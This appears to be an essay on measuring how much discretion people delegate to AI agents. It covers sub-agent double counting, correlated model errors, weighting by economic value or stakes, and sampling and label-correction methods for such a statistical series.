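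The new deployments score 0.20, well below the average at the start of the year. But the average across all 1,300 deployments in force has risen slightly, to 0.31. Anyone who looked only at the new deployments would wrongly conclude that agents were getting less discretion.

The national accounts also have separate lines for changes that do not come from transactions, such as the loss of buildings in a natural disaster or a change in asset prices. A measure of agents' discretion would need similar lines. A provider might withdraw a model, which would stop every agent built on it, or the weights on the scores might change because a kind of task had become more valuable. Separate lines would show how much of the change came from principals' own choices.

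The retailer's 1,340 units are a flow of use over a year, and would be about half as large over six months. A stock doesn't depend on the length of the period. An agent that is allowed to make payments but sits idle all year adds to the stock but not to the count of tasks. Either figure can make a useful series, as long as the series uses the same one throughout.

The ideal source for a stock would be a register of when each deployment began, changed and ended. Without one, researchers could score the same group of deployments every year and add a sample of new ones.

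### Agents that direct other agents

Some agents hand parts of their work to sub-agents, which are separate AI sessions with their own jobs. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found 450 sub-agents set up in 131 software repositories, an average of about 3.4 each. Most of these repositories had one or two, but one had 17.

Adding a sub-agent's score to the main agent's would count some discretion twice, because the sub-agent's discretion is part of what a person or organisation has already given the main agent. The main agent can decide much of what a sub-agent may do. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project to write computer-checkable proofs in mathematical physics, in which the main agent chose each sub-agent's role, instructions, files and model, and the sub-agent could not see the main agent's conversation. In *ClawArena-Team*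 (2026), a test of how well AI models manage sub-agents, the main agent can give a sub-agent access only to files that the main agent can reach itself.

Suppose a company gives an agent 12 units of discretion over planning a conference. The agent passes 5 units to a sub-agent for catering and 3 to a sub-agent for travel, and the travel sub-agent passes 1 unit to another that books taxis. Adding the four agents' units gives 12 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 21, although the company granted only 12.

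National accounts avoid the same error with goods. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) gives the example of a manufacturer that buys fibreglass, rubber and aluminium to make kayaks. Its gross output is its revenue from kayaks, and its value added is that revenue minus the cost of the materials and of running the factory. The value added of all industries sums to GDP, but their total gross output counts the fibreglass twice, once when its maker sells it and again in the price of the kayak. Joint Economic Committee Republicans (2014) put total US gross output at nearly double GDP.

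The equivalent for agents is

net discretion = discretion received − discretion passed on

The main agent then has 12 − 8 = 4 units, the catering sub-agent has 5, the travel sub-agent has 3 − 1 = 2 and the taxi sub-agent has 1, for a total of 12. Passing units on lowers one agent's score and raises another's by the same amount, so the total always equals what people and organisations originally granted. A statistician who wants only the society's total can therefore ignore sub-agents and add up the original grants.

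The comparison with kayaks is imperfect because the manufacturer uses up its fibreglass, while a main agent can often redo or overrule what a sub-agent has done. The subtraction is a bookkeeping rule and doesn't mean that the main agent has lost control of those 8 units. The rule applies only within one principal's chain of agents. If the catering sub-agent haggles with a caterer's sales agent, the caterer has granted its agent separate discretion, which also belongs in the total.

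The amount of double counting will probably change from year to year, which would distort a series more than a constant amount would. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that many of the most sophisticated agents of the previous year had run as a single conversation, whereas systems of several agents could now work for hours. As the number of sub-agents per job grows, a simple sum would rise even if people granted no more discretion than before. The average could fall meanwhile, since many sub-agents have narrow tasks and would get low scores.

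The companies that run the models may be unable to tell which requests belong together. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions on its public API, which other developers' software uses to access its models. A label identifying the original grant would solve much of this problem if each agent attached it to its own requests and passed it on to its sub-agents. Providers would have to agree on a common format, because the agents in one chain may run on models from different companies.

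### Counting what people decide

Calculating the share also requires D, and nobody has counted everything that people decide. Most human decisions leave no record. Studies of reliance on AI help little, because most of those that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno discuss look at people's intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use, and few observe whether people rely on AI in consequential decisions.

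It is also unclear what counts as a decision. Buying a box of gloves might be one decision or five. National accountants faced a similar question about production. They count vegetables that a household grows for itself, but not the cooking, cleaning and childcare its members do for one another. The United Nations' draft calls this boundary a deliberate compromise. A count of decisions would also need a boundary, and people would no doubt argue about where to draw it.

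The most practical starting point is probably areas such as loan applications, insurance claims and invoices, where every case leaves a record whether a person or an agent decides it. Suppose a bank decides 10,000 loan applications a year and gives 2,000 of them to agents with a score of 0.6. The share is then 2,000 × 0.6 / 10,000, or 12 percent.

Loan officers follow rules too, so the bank doesn't leave all of the other 88 percent to its employees' judgment. If they score 0.3 on the other 8,000 applications, they have 2,400 units of discretion and the agents have 1,200, leaving aside any say that staff have in the agents' cases. The agents would then hold a third of the discretion in the bank's lending. This share may be more useful than the 12 percent to someone who wants to know how much is left to people, but calculating it requires scoring the staff with the same lists as the agents.

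Agents make thousands of small choices that no person made before, such as hourly checks of a supplier's prices. Counting whole cases, such as loan applications, also keeps these choices from inflating AI's share.

Researchers could also estimate how fast the share is changing without knowing its level, by dividing the growth factor of the total by the growth factor of D. If the retailer's total, which rose from 320 units to 1,340, were the total for a whole society, and the number of tasks in that society had grown by 5 percent, the share would have grown by a factor of 4.19 / 1.05, or about 4, whether it started at 0.01 percent or at 1 percent. The estimate's accuracy depends on the guess about D, which could also grow quickly if agents take on a lot of work that nobody did before.

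### Agents that err together

Two societies can have the same total and face very different risks. Suppose each of 1,000 payment agents has a 1 percent chance of making a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about ten agents fail each day, and the number rarely reaches 20. If all the agents run on one model and fail together, all 1,000 fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. Both cases average ten errors a day. Stein warns that an alignment failure in a widely used model would reach every agent built on it. He adds that one bad update could cause failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure if those agents can act in high-stakes settings around the world.

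Statisticians have a formula for how many independent agents a group is worth. For N agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to ten copies of a small model that bet on questions with two possible answers. The correlation was about 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, because the effective number of forecasters can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, so even 1,000 copies would count as about 1.4. When the copies had different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Pairs of different models had a correlation of about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

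These figures come from small models answering questions about common misconceptions, which may make the models look more alike than they would on other work. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger comparison of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

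Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview at any firm. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, would have got none. Some of that gap may be legitimate, since every firm might sensibly reject an applicant who is a poor fit for the job.

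That is one example of a wider difficulty with measuring correlation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement we expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we include. Suppose two independent models each get 70 percent of questions right. If every question is equally hard, they will both be right or both be wrong 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. But if half the questions are easy, with a 95 percent chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 45 percent chance, they will agree about 70 percent of the time. Someone expecting 58 percent would think the models seemed to be copying each other, when they had only found the same questions difficult.

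A simpler figure to publish next to the total is a concentration index, which doesn't require anyone to estimate a correlation. If sₘ is the fraction of all agents' discretion that belongs to agents running on model m, then

concentration = Σ sₘ²

The index is 1 if a single model accounts for everything and 0.1 if ten models have equal shares. If three models account for 70, 20 and 10 percent, it is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, close to the 0.5 for two models with equal shares. The index treats different models as unrelated, so given what Kim and colleagues found, it probably overstates how independent agents are.

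## Weighting by economic value or by stakes

The retailer's total grew 4.2-fold when every task counted once, whether an agent fixed a typo on the website or paid a supplier. Most people would want some tasks to count for more, but they would disagree about which. An economist might weight a task by what it is worth, and a bank regulator by how much damage a bad decision could do. Suppose a coding task is worth $60 and a payment only $5, because a person can make a payment in a few minutes. Suppose also that a bad payment does 50 times as much damage as a bad piece of code. The same units of discretion then give three different results:

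| Weights (coding, payments) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task counts (1, 1) | 320 | 1,340 | 4.2-fold |
| Economic value ($60, $5) | 16,450 | 75,450 | 4.6-fold |
| Stakes (1, 50) | 2,770 | 5,750 | 2.1-fold |

Discretion over coding grew 4.6-fold, from 270 units to 1,250, and discretion over payments grew 1.8-fold, from 50 to 90. Each result in the table is an average of those two growth rates, weighted by each domain's share of the year 1 total. Payments make up 16 percent of that total by task count, 1.5 percent by value and 90 percent by stakes. Any set of positive weights gives a result between 1.8 and 4.6, so the choice of weights matters only to the extent that the growth rates differ.

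### Human time and wages

Few agent tasks have their own price. The usual substitute is the cost of paying a person to do the task, which is the hours they would need multiplied by their hourly wage. Multiplying each task's cost by its discretion score and adding up the results gives a value-weighted total.

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, estimated what the work in 100,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude would have cost without AI. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long a professional would have needed. The researchers matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and multiplied the median time for each task by the average wage in the task's occupation. The average task would have taken a person about 1.4 hours and cost $55. Management tasks averaged $133 and food preparation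 tasks $8.

Tasks could be weighted by time replaced, which is how long a person would have needed without AI, or by time saved. The two are almost equal for writing a curriculum, where users spent 11 minutes on work that would have taken 4.5 hours, but they differ widely for checking diagnostic images, where AI saved only 20 percent of the time. Time saved is what matters for productivity, but time replaced seems better suited to a series on discretion, because the score d already accounts for decisions that people keep and weighting by time saved would partly discount for them again.

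Claude's time estimates are rough but somewhat informative. Tamkin and McCrory tested them on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, although the developers knew the code and Claude saw only a title and a description. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, so a series using its estimates would give too little weight to large tasks. Wages can also overstate what a task is worth. For example, a parent might ask an agent for a curriculum that would cost $115 in a teacher's time, but be unwilling to pay a teacher $20 for it.

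### From tasks to the whole economy

Tamkin and McCrory went on to estimate the effect on US productivity. For each task they took the occupation's share of all wages, the share of working time that the occupation spends on the task, and the gain in speed, and they added up the products:

gain = Σ (share of wages) × (share of time) × ln(time without AI / time with AI)

For example, Claude estimated that programmers spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code. If programmers earned 1 percent of all wages and AI cut the time for this task by 80 percent, the task would add 0.01 × 0.23 × ln 5, or about 0.4 percent, to the productivity of the whole workforce. Tasks that did not appear in the sample added nothing. The gains from all tasks, spread over ten years, came to 1.8 percent a year, which would double the recent growth rate. This figure assumes the whole economy adopts AI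 within the ten years and the models never improve.

The justification for adding up gains in this way is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write it as

d log TFP = Σ λᵢ d log Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, λᵢ is its sales divided by GDP, and TFP (total factor productivity) is output for a given amount of labour and capital. If oil sales equal 2 percent of GDP and oil producers become 1 percent less efficient, the economy's output falls by 0.02 percent. We can calculate this without knowing who buys the oil or what they make with it, because in a perfectly competitive market every buyer values an extra barrel at its price, so sales already reflect how much the oil matters.

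The weights in such estimates are less controversial than the time saved per task. The economist Daron Acemoglu used the same framework but found a smaller gain. *AI Economics* (2026) attributes the whole difference to his figures for time saved, which he took from controlled experiments. A saving of 80 percent enters the formula as 1.61, while the 26 percent saving from one trial that Tamkin and McCrory mention enters as 0.30.

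*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) added estimates of how often Claude succeeds, and The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes the effect on the productivity forecast. For requests sent by other software, the success rate was about 60 percent on tasks of under an hour and about 45 percent on tasks of over five hours. A series on discretion should probably still count failed tasks in full, because an agent that fails at a task still had discretion over how to do it.

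Value weights also make the share easier to calculate, because governments publish total wages but nobody counts all decisions. Suppose the retailer pays its staff $3 million in year 2, and its agents do work that would have cost another $301,000. The share left to the agents' judgment is $75,450 / $3,301,000, or about 2.3 percent. This method is less suited to tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do.

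Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes in a perfectly competitive economy. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, notes that oil sales rose from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980, as supply shocks drove up the price. The same cut in supply would therefore have done about four times as much damage in 1980. Baqaee and Farhi also compare Walmart with electricity generation. Each has sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP, so the theorem gives them equal weight, but a large cut in electricity would do far more harm than a similar cut at Walmart. An agent that controls part of the power grid could have the same value weight as one that plans a supermarket's promotions. Value weights are a good measure of how much of the economy's work people leave to agents, but a poor guide to the harm agents can do through serious mistakes.

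### Tokens as a stand-in for value

AI companies already count tokens for billing, so weighting deployments by tokens would be much easier than estimating hours and wages. Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 offers some evidence that token use rises with pay. Among work conversations, those about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

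But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn $68 an hour and statistical assistants $24, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens. A task's value depends on its length as well as the hourly wage, so tokens could still be proportional to value here if the statistical assistant's task took about 57 times as long as the pharmacist's. That might be true of a long data analysis and a quick question about a dose. Even so, an error about the dose could be much more serious, and a token count would give it almost no weight.

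Weighting tasks by tokens would also raise the average discretion score, because it would count the agents with the most autonomy most heavily. Anthropic found that the kinds of output on which users gave Claude the most autonomy tended to use the most tokens, with a correlation of 0.68 in chats and in Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. Anthropic also did not adjust its token counts for which model served the conversation. If a new model thinks longer before it answers, its tasks would gain weight even if the tasks were the same. Tokens may be good enough for filling gaps between proper estimates of value, as long as someone checks them against hours and wages for each kind of work and each new model.

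### Rating the stakes

O*NET also has a measure of stakes, a 0-to-100 rating of occupations' decisions, which Stein used to identify high-stakes tools. He classed ratings above 75 as high, 50 to 75 as medium and under 50 as low. His examples are software testing (low), building websites (medium) and executing financial trades (high).

The rating describes an occupation rather than a task, so an agent that books meeting rooms for surgeons could get a surgeon's rating. An AI model could instead rate the risk of each action, as Claude did in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. That would distinguish booking a room from performing surgery, but the ratings might shift whenever a new model replaced the old one.

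Either kind of rating has little effect as a weight if statisticians use the numbers unadjusted. Suppose coding is rated 45 and payments 80. The retailer's total then grows 3.9-fold, close to the 4.2-fold growth in the unweighted total, because a payment counts for less than twice as much as a coding task. Like the autonomy ratings, these numbers only rank tasks, so statisticians need some evidence about actual harm to set a ratio of 1 to 50.

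### How Canada weights crimes

Statistics Canada has published an index with weights of this kind since 2009. Its older crime rate counts a murder and an act of vandalism equally. In 2004, Canada's police chiefs asked for a measure that reflected seriousness, according to Statistics Canada's *The Crime Severity Index*. Minor thefts and mischief made up about 40 percent of police-reported crime, so they largely determined whether the crime rate rose or fell.

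The weight for each offence is the proportion of convicted offenders who go to prison, multiplied by the average length of their sentences in days. If courts imprison half of those convicted of an offence, for an average of 60 days, its weight is 30. Moreau, in *Understanding and using the police-reported Crime Severity Index*, gives a weight of over 8,200 for murder and 29 for property theft, so one murder counts as much as about 280 thefts. With qᵢ for the number of offences of type i and wᵢ for the weight, the index is

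index = 100 × (Σ qᵢwᵢ / population) / (the same figure for 2006)

Statistics Canada's *Police-reported crime statistics in Canada, 2025* (2026) puts the index at 75.01, about a quarter below its 2006 level. The index fell 5 percent in 2025, while the ordinary crime rate fell 2 percent. Shoplifting rose 11 percent, but breaking and entering, which has a larger weight, fell 11 percent.

The designers considered public opinion, the financial cost of crimes and maximum penalties as sources of weights. They chose court sentences because courts across the country already produced the data and the results did not depend on the statisticians' opinions. *The Methodology of the Police-Reported Crime Severity Index* (Babyak, Alavi and colleagues, 2009) describes some of the cleaning this required. For example, a change in the criminal code had made a homicide with a 25-year sentence look like impaired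 driving. The statisticians removed about 1,400 such outliers from some five million records. For offences with too few convictions, they used the weights of similar offences with similar maximum penalties.

An equivalent weight for each kind of agent decision would be the share of bad decisions that cause a loss, multiplied by the average size of that loss. The figures could come from insurance claims and incident reports. Rare disasters would need substitute weights, as rare crimes do.

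Critics of the Canadian index object that a sentence depends on the offender as well as the crime. Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud (2016), in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, argue that a murder does the same harm whether or not the murderer has a criminal record. They therefore use the starting point in the English and Welsh sentencing guidelines for someone with no previous convictions, which is 5,475 days for murder and two for shoplifting. They also worry that judges react to news coverage, and the University of Cambridge describes actual sentencing as "shifting sands". Sherman calls weights from actual sentences poor measurement, but recommends using them where governments publish them because official figures have more legitimacy. Weights from insurance claims would have a similar flaw, since payouts depend partly on the victim's wealth and the lawyers' skill.

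*Crime index paints skewed picture of small town life* (Duffy, 2022) reports that Duncan, a British Columbia city of 5,000, scored 192 on the crime index when the provincial average was 93. Its mayor said that the city's police and other services deal with a surrounding population of 40,000, but the index divides by residents alone. A single homicide can also greatly change a small town's score. Statistics Canada decided not to publish the index for places with fewer than 1,000 people and to attach a warning for those with fewer than 5,000. If statisticians divided agents' discretion by the number of residents, a city whose firms run agents for customers all over the world would have the same problem as Duncan.

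### Fixed and updated weights

Weights go out of date, so statisticians have to decide which year's weights to use. With u for units of discretion and w for the weight on each unit, the two standard formulas for growth from year 1 to year 2 are

Laspeyres index = Σ w₁u₂ / Σ w₁u₁

Paasche index = Σ w₂u₂ / Σ w₂u₁

The Laspeyres index applies the old weights to both years, and the Paasche index applies the new ones. The choice matters a lot if the weights are the prices firms pay for agents' work, because those prices can fall quickly. Suppose the price of a coding task drops from $60 to $3, while the price of a payment stays at $5. The retailer's Laspeyres index is 4.6 and its Paasche index is 4.0. The Laspeyres index is higher because it weights coding, which grew fastest, at its old, higher price. Economists often use the geometric mean of the two, called the Fisher index, which is 4.3 here.

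Valuing each year at its own prices and comparing the results would be a much worse mistake. The total would fall from $16,450 to $4,200, as if the retailer had taken back three quarters of its agents' discretion. Oil's share of world GDP rose when oil was scarce, and by the same logic coding's share of spending on AI could shrink as coding became abundant, even if agents were writing most of the world's software.

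Weights based on human wages are less sensitive to AI price cuts, because a programmer's pay does not drop each time an AI company makes one. Wages may still change as agents take over work, so a long series needs its weights updated periodically. Chain indices, like those in the national accounts, can do this by using recent weights for each year's comparison.

Statistics Canada updates its crime weights every five years. It tested annual updates and got very similar national results, but preferred the longer interval because annual updates would have mixed changes in sentencing with changes in crime every year. In the year of an update, it calculates the index with both sets of weights and uses the ratio to join the old series to the new one. In another test, the designers doubled the weights for robbery, homicide, assault and weapons offences from 2003 on, and the trend still depended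 mostly on the number of crimes.

If the retailer's series raises the stakes weight for payments from 50 to 80 in year 2, that year's total jumps from 5,750 to 8,450, although no agent has gained any discretion. Multiplying the totals from year 2 onward by 5,750 / 8,450, or about 0.68, removes the jump. If Bureau of AI's index had used the same method when it added the OpenRouter data, the new source would not have contributed to that month's jump.

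Sometimes the jump reflects a real change in risk. If banks stopped reversing mistaken transfers, each payment an agent made would be riskier, and linking would hide the change. Publishing a table of the weights with the series would keep it visible.

### One number or several

Sherman and colleagues compare their harm index to a consumer price index, which people can follow without knowing the price of every item. They argue that a single total also makes it harder to pick whichever type of crime suits a story. People could be selective about agents in the same way. In the retailer's case, an AI company could cite the tighter limits on payments and a critic could cite the spread of coding agents, and both would be correct.

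Any weighting lets a fall in discretion over one activity offset a rise in discretion over another. Suppose that in year 3 the retailer doubles its agents' discretion over payments, from 90 units to 180, while their discretion over coding falls by 1 percent. Weighted by economic value, payments add $450 and coding subtracts $750. The series therefore falls, even though most people who worry about agents would want to know that discretion over payments had doubled.

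Stakes weights make such offsetting harder but do not prevent it. Canada's crime index counts a murder as much as 280 thefts, yet non-violent crime still makes up 63 percent of the index. If statisticians raised the weights on grave decisions further, a handful of cases would dominate the series, and it would fluctuate like the index for a small town.

Canada dealt with this by publishing separate indexes for violent and non-violent crime alongside the overall one. Stein's three bands would allow similar separate measures for agents. If coding were in the low band and payments in the high band, the retailer's series would show 4.6-fold growth in the low band and 1.8-fold growth in the high band, and neither trend would obscure the other. Tasks should stay in the same band unless there is new evidence about their stakes, because a slight change in a rating could otherwise move thousands of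 agents across a boundary.

Separate bands still need weights within them. Between 2004 and 2006, the number of violent crimes per person in Canada fell slightly because the least serious assaults became less common. But attempted murders rose by 22 percent and robberies by 10 percent, and the violent crime index, which weights crimes by seriousness, rose by 4 percent. A count of agents' actions in a high-stakes band could be misleading in the same way if a $50 refund counted as much as a transfer of a company's pension fund.

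A high-stakes band would also give firms a reason to label their agents as lower-stakes. Sherman and colleagues expect a similar temptation with serious crimes, but note that these are few enough to audit cheaply. Agents that can move large sums or change medical records are probably also few enough. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the bands first, with a stakes-weighted total next to them, and to release the underlying figures so that readers can try other weights.

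## Sampling from millions of deployments

Epstein and O'Halloran could code a summary of every law in their sample, but nobody could do that by hand for every AI agent in a country, many of which people set up, change and shut down within weeks. A society-wide series would need a sample that supports estimates about all the deployments left out of it.

### Calls, sessions and deployments

Researchers can sample tool calls, sessions (single runs of work, each made up of many calls) or whole deployments. For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, where it could not link calls into sessions. It warns that such a sample overrepresents deployments that make long sequences of calls, such as coding agents that repeatedly edit files.

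The effect can be large. Suppose half of a society's deployments make 990 calls a month each and have a discretion score of 0.2, while the other half make 10 calls a month each and score 0.8. The average deployment scores 0.50. But 99 percent of the calls come from the busy deployments, so the average call scores

(990 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 0.206

Both figures are correct, but the average by call can change even when discretion does not. If a new model splits the quiet agents' work into 100 small calls instead of 10, the average by call rises to 0.255, although the agents have no more to decide than before.

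A provider can solve this by dividing each call's weight by the number of calls its deployment made. In a sample of 1,000 calls, about 990 come from busy deployments and get a weight of 1/990 each, while the other ten get a weight of 1/10 each. Each group's weights add up to 1, so the weighted average is (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.50. The provider needs a label on each call that identifies the deployment, and a count of all the calls the deployment made that month. A customer's account number can't serve as this label if the customer runs several deployments.

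The repair costs precision, because half of the result now depends on ten calls. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size. If aᵢ is the weight on call i, it is

(Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ² = 2² / (990 × (1/990)² + 10 × (1/10)²) ≈ 40

So the 1,000 calls give about as precise an estimate as 40 equally weighted calls. A provider with a list of its deployments would do better to sample deployments from the list and then look at a few sessions from each. Similarly, when Anthropic linked survey answers to people's use of Claude, it took at most 20 sessions from each person so that the heaviest users could not dominate the sample.

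Calls from one deployment also tend to resemble each other. A million calls from 1,000 deployments may contain little more information about discretion than 1,000 scores would, and a margin of error that treats the calls as independent will be much too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 comparison of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, had the same problem because its 65,704 pairs of review comments came from only 82 papers. It calculated its margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole papers, each with all its pairs.

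### Unequal chances of selection

Samples often give some deployments a better chance of selection than others, by accident or on purpose. The standard way to allow for this is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which two American statisticians published in 1952. It divides each sampled value by the chance that the sample would include it. A deployment with a 1 in 50 chance of selection therefore counts 50 times, for itself and for 49 others. In the notation that *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2026) uses for the chance of selection, πᵢ, the estimate of total discretion is

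estimated total = Σ wᵢdᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum covers only the deployments in the sample. Deployment i enters the sample with probability πᵢ and adds wᵢdᵢ/πᵢ when it does. Over all the samples that statisticians could have drawn, it adds wᵢdᵢ on average, which is exactly what it contributes to the true total. To estimate the average score, they can estimate the total of the weights in the same way and divide.

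The method works only if every deployment has a known, nonzero chance of selection. *A Counterfactual Framework for Estimating Infectious Disease Prevalence under Repeated Testing* (2026) deals with a case in which people's chances of being tested keep changing because they depend on earlier tests. Testing also changes what it measures, since people who test positive isolate and infect fewer others. Audits of agents could have a similar effect if firms tightened an agent's limits after learning it was in the sample.

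### Sampling in proportion to size

Auditors have long dealt with accounts in which a few large payments matter more than thousands of small ones. One of their methods, monetary-unit sampling, selects individual euros instead of payments. An auditor who wants to check about 50 payments out of a total of €1 million can line up all the payments, choose a random starting point, pick every 20,000th euro and check the payments that contain those euros. A €2,000 payment has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, and a €10,000 payment has a 1 in 2 chance. Any payment of €20,000 or more is certain to be selected.

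The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) sets out this method for audits of spending from EU funds. Auditors who use it must check every payment above the selection interval, with narrow exceptions, and then calculate a new interval for the rest. They may divide the spending by region, value, type of project or risk into groups called strata, and sample each one separately. A statistical sample must have at least 30 items, including at least three from each stratum that the auditors sample at random.

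If statisticians select n deployments in proportion to their weights, and W is the sum of all the weights, then πᵢ = nwᵢ/W. The weights in the Horvitz–Thompson formula cancel:

estimated total = Σ wᵢdᵢ / (nwᵢ/W) = W × (Σ dᵢ / n)

The plain average of the sampled scores then estimates the weighted average for the whole society, assuming no single deployment is large enough to be certain of selection. Statisticians would add any deployments that large separately, as the auditors do.

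### Rare deployments with high stakes

A simple random sample, which gives every deployment the same chance, can fail badly when a few deployments carry most of the weight. Suppose a country has a million deployments, and 100 of them control things like power stations and payment systems:

| | Deployments | Weight each | Score | Units of weighted discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 1 | 0.2 | 199,980 |
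| High-stakes | 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | | 699,980 |

A simple random sample of 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing none of the 100. The estimated total is then 200,000, less than a third of the true figure. If the sample contains one of them, the estimate is about 5.2 million, more than seven times the true figure. The errors average out over many samples, so the method is statistically unbiased, but almost every individual estimate is far off. A monthly series would stay near 200,000 and jump to 5.2 million or more about once every ten months.

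With the same budget, statisticians could score all 100 high-stakes deployments and a random 900 of the others. The high-stakes part of the total would then have no sampling error. If the other deployments' scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical error in the total would be only about 0.5 percent.

This requires knowing which deployments have high stakes before scoring them. If one of the 100 were mistakenly placed in the ordinary stratum and then sampled, it would count 1,111 times and add about 5.6 million to the estimate. The high-stakes stratum should therefore include borderline cases, because wrongly including a harmless agent adds only one check.

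Social networks have the same difficulty when they estimate how much of their content breaks the rules. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) describes violations that occur in only 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 items, so on many days reviewers find none, even in a carefully chosen sample. It suggests publishing an upper limit for the rate instead of a best guess. A monthly figure for agents' most dangerous decisions might also need to be an upper limit.

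Pinterest's system is probably a good model for a daily or monthly series on agents. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how it estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each day the system samples items, with each item's chance of selection depending on its views multiplied by a risk score from a separate model. A small constant keeps every item's chance above zero, and items without a risk score get a typical one. A language model then decides whether each sampled item breaks the policy, and the system divides each item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection.

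The risk score affects only which items the system examines, so a less accurate score widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the estimate. A rough rating of an agent's stakes could guide sampling in the same way, even if it were too crude to use as a weight. The system also stores how many views each sampled item got in each country and each part of the site, so one daily sample provides separate figures for all of them.

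### Correcting a classifier's mistakes

Pinterest cut its labelling costs by more than 90 percent by using a language model instead of human reviewers. A series on agents would almost certainly use a model too, and a larger sample would not remove the model's labelling errors. Anthropic reports that 0.8 percent of the tool calls in its sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made that judgment, and some of its labels must be wrong.

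Two error rates are enough to correct the figure. Sensitivity is the proportion of irreversible actions that the model flags, and specificity is the proportion of reversible actions that it leaves unflagged. If p is the proportion of all actions that it flags, then

true rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. Suppose Claude's sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.995. These are assumptions for the example, not measured values. The corrected rate is

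(0.008 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.003 / 0.795 ≈ 0.4 percent

So the true rate would be about half of what Claude reported. Out of 100,000 actions, about 377 would be irreversible, and Claude would flag 302 of them. It would also wrongly flag 0.5 percent of the other 99,623, or 498. Most of the 800 total flags would therefore be false.

With an event this rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. If sensitivity were 0.60 instead of 0.80, the corrected rate would be 0.5 percent. If specificity were 0.998 instead of 0.995, the corrected rate would be 0.75 percent, and if specificity were 0.990, it would be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the formula gives a meaningless negative result whenever the flagged rate is below the false positive rate. A negative result means the assumed specificity is too low or chance lowered the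 flagged rate.

Specificity therefore has to be known very precisely. If people checked 1,000 reversible actions, the margin of error on the corrected rate would be about 0.55 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. With 20,000 checks, it would be about 0.12 points. A million machine labels would not reduce either margin. Rates of common events are far easier to correct, because a few false flags barely change a rate of 30 percent.

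A low flagged rate can also hide a serious problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) finds that an AI judge looking for faults in agents that handle real transactions catches only about a fifth of the kinds of fault that exist. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, which is very little evidence of how many faults there were. If such a judge flagged 10 percent of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29 to 56 percent. This calculation is only a rough illustration, because the judge's sensitivity is for kinds of fault, while its flags are for single turns in a conversation. The same mismatch would arise if an agent series used error rates measured on whole sessions to correct labels on single calls.

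### Combining human and machine scores

The Rogan–Gladen formula is for yes-or-no labels, but discretion scores can take any value from 0 to 1. A method called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from older survey techniques, works for both. A model scores a very large sample, and people score a small random sample that the model also scores. Then

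estimate = average machine score + average of (human score − machine score)

where the second average covers only the deployments that people checked. Suppose a model scores a million deployments and their average is 0.34. People score 500 others, with an average of 0.29, and the model gives those 500 an average of 0.35. The model's scores are 0.06 too high on average, so the estimate is 0.34 − 0.06 = 0.28.

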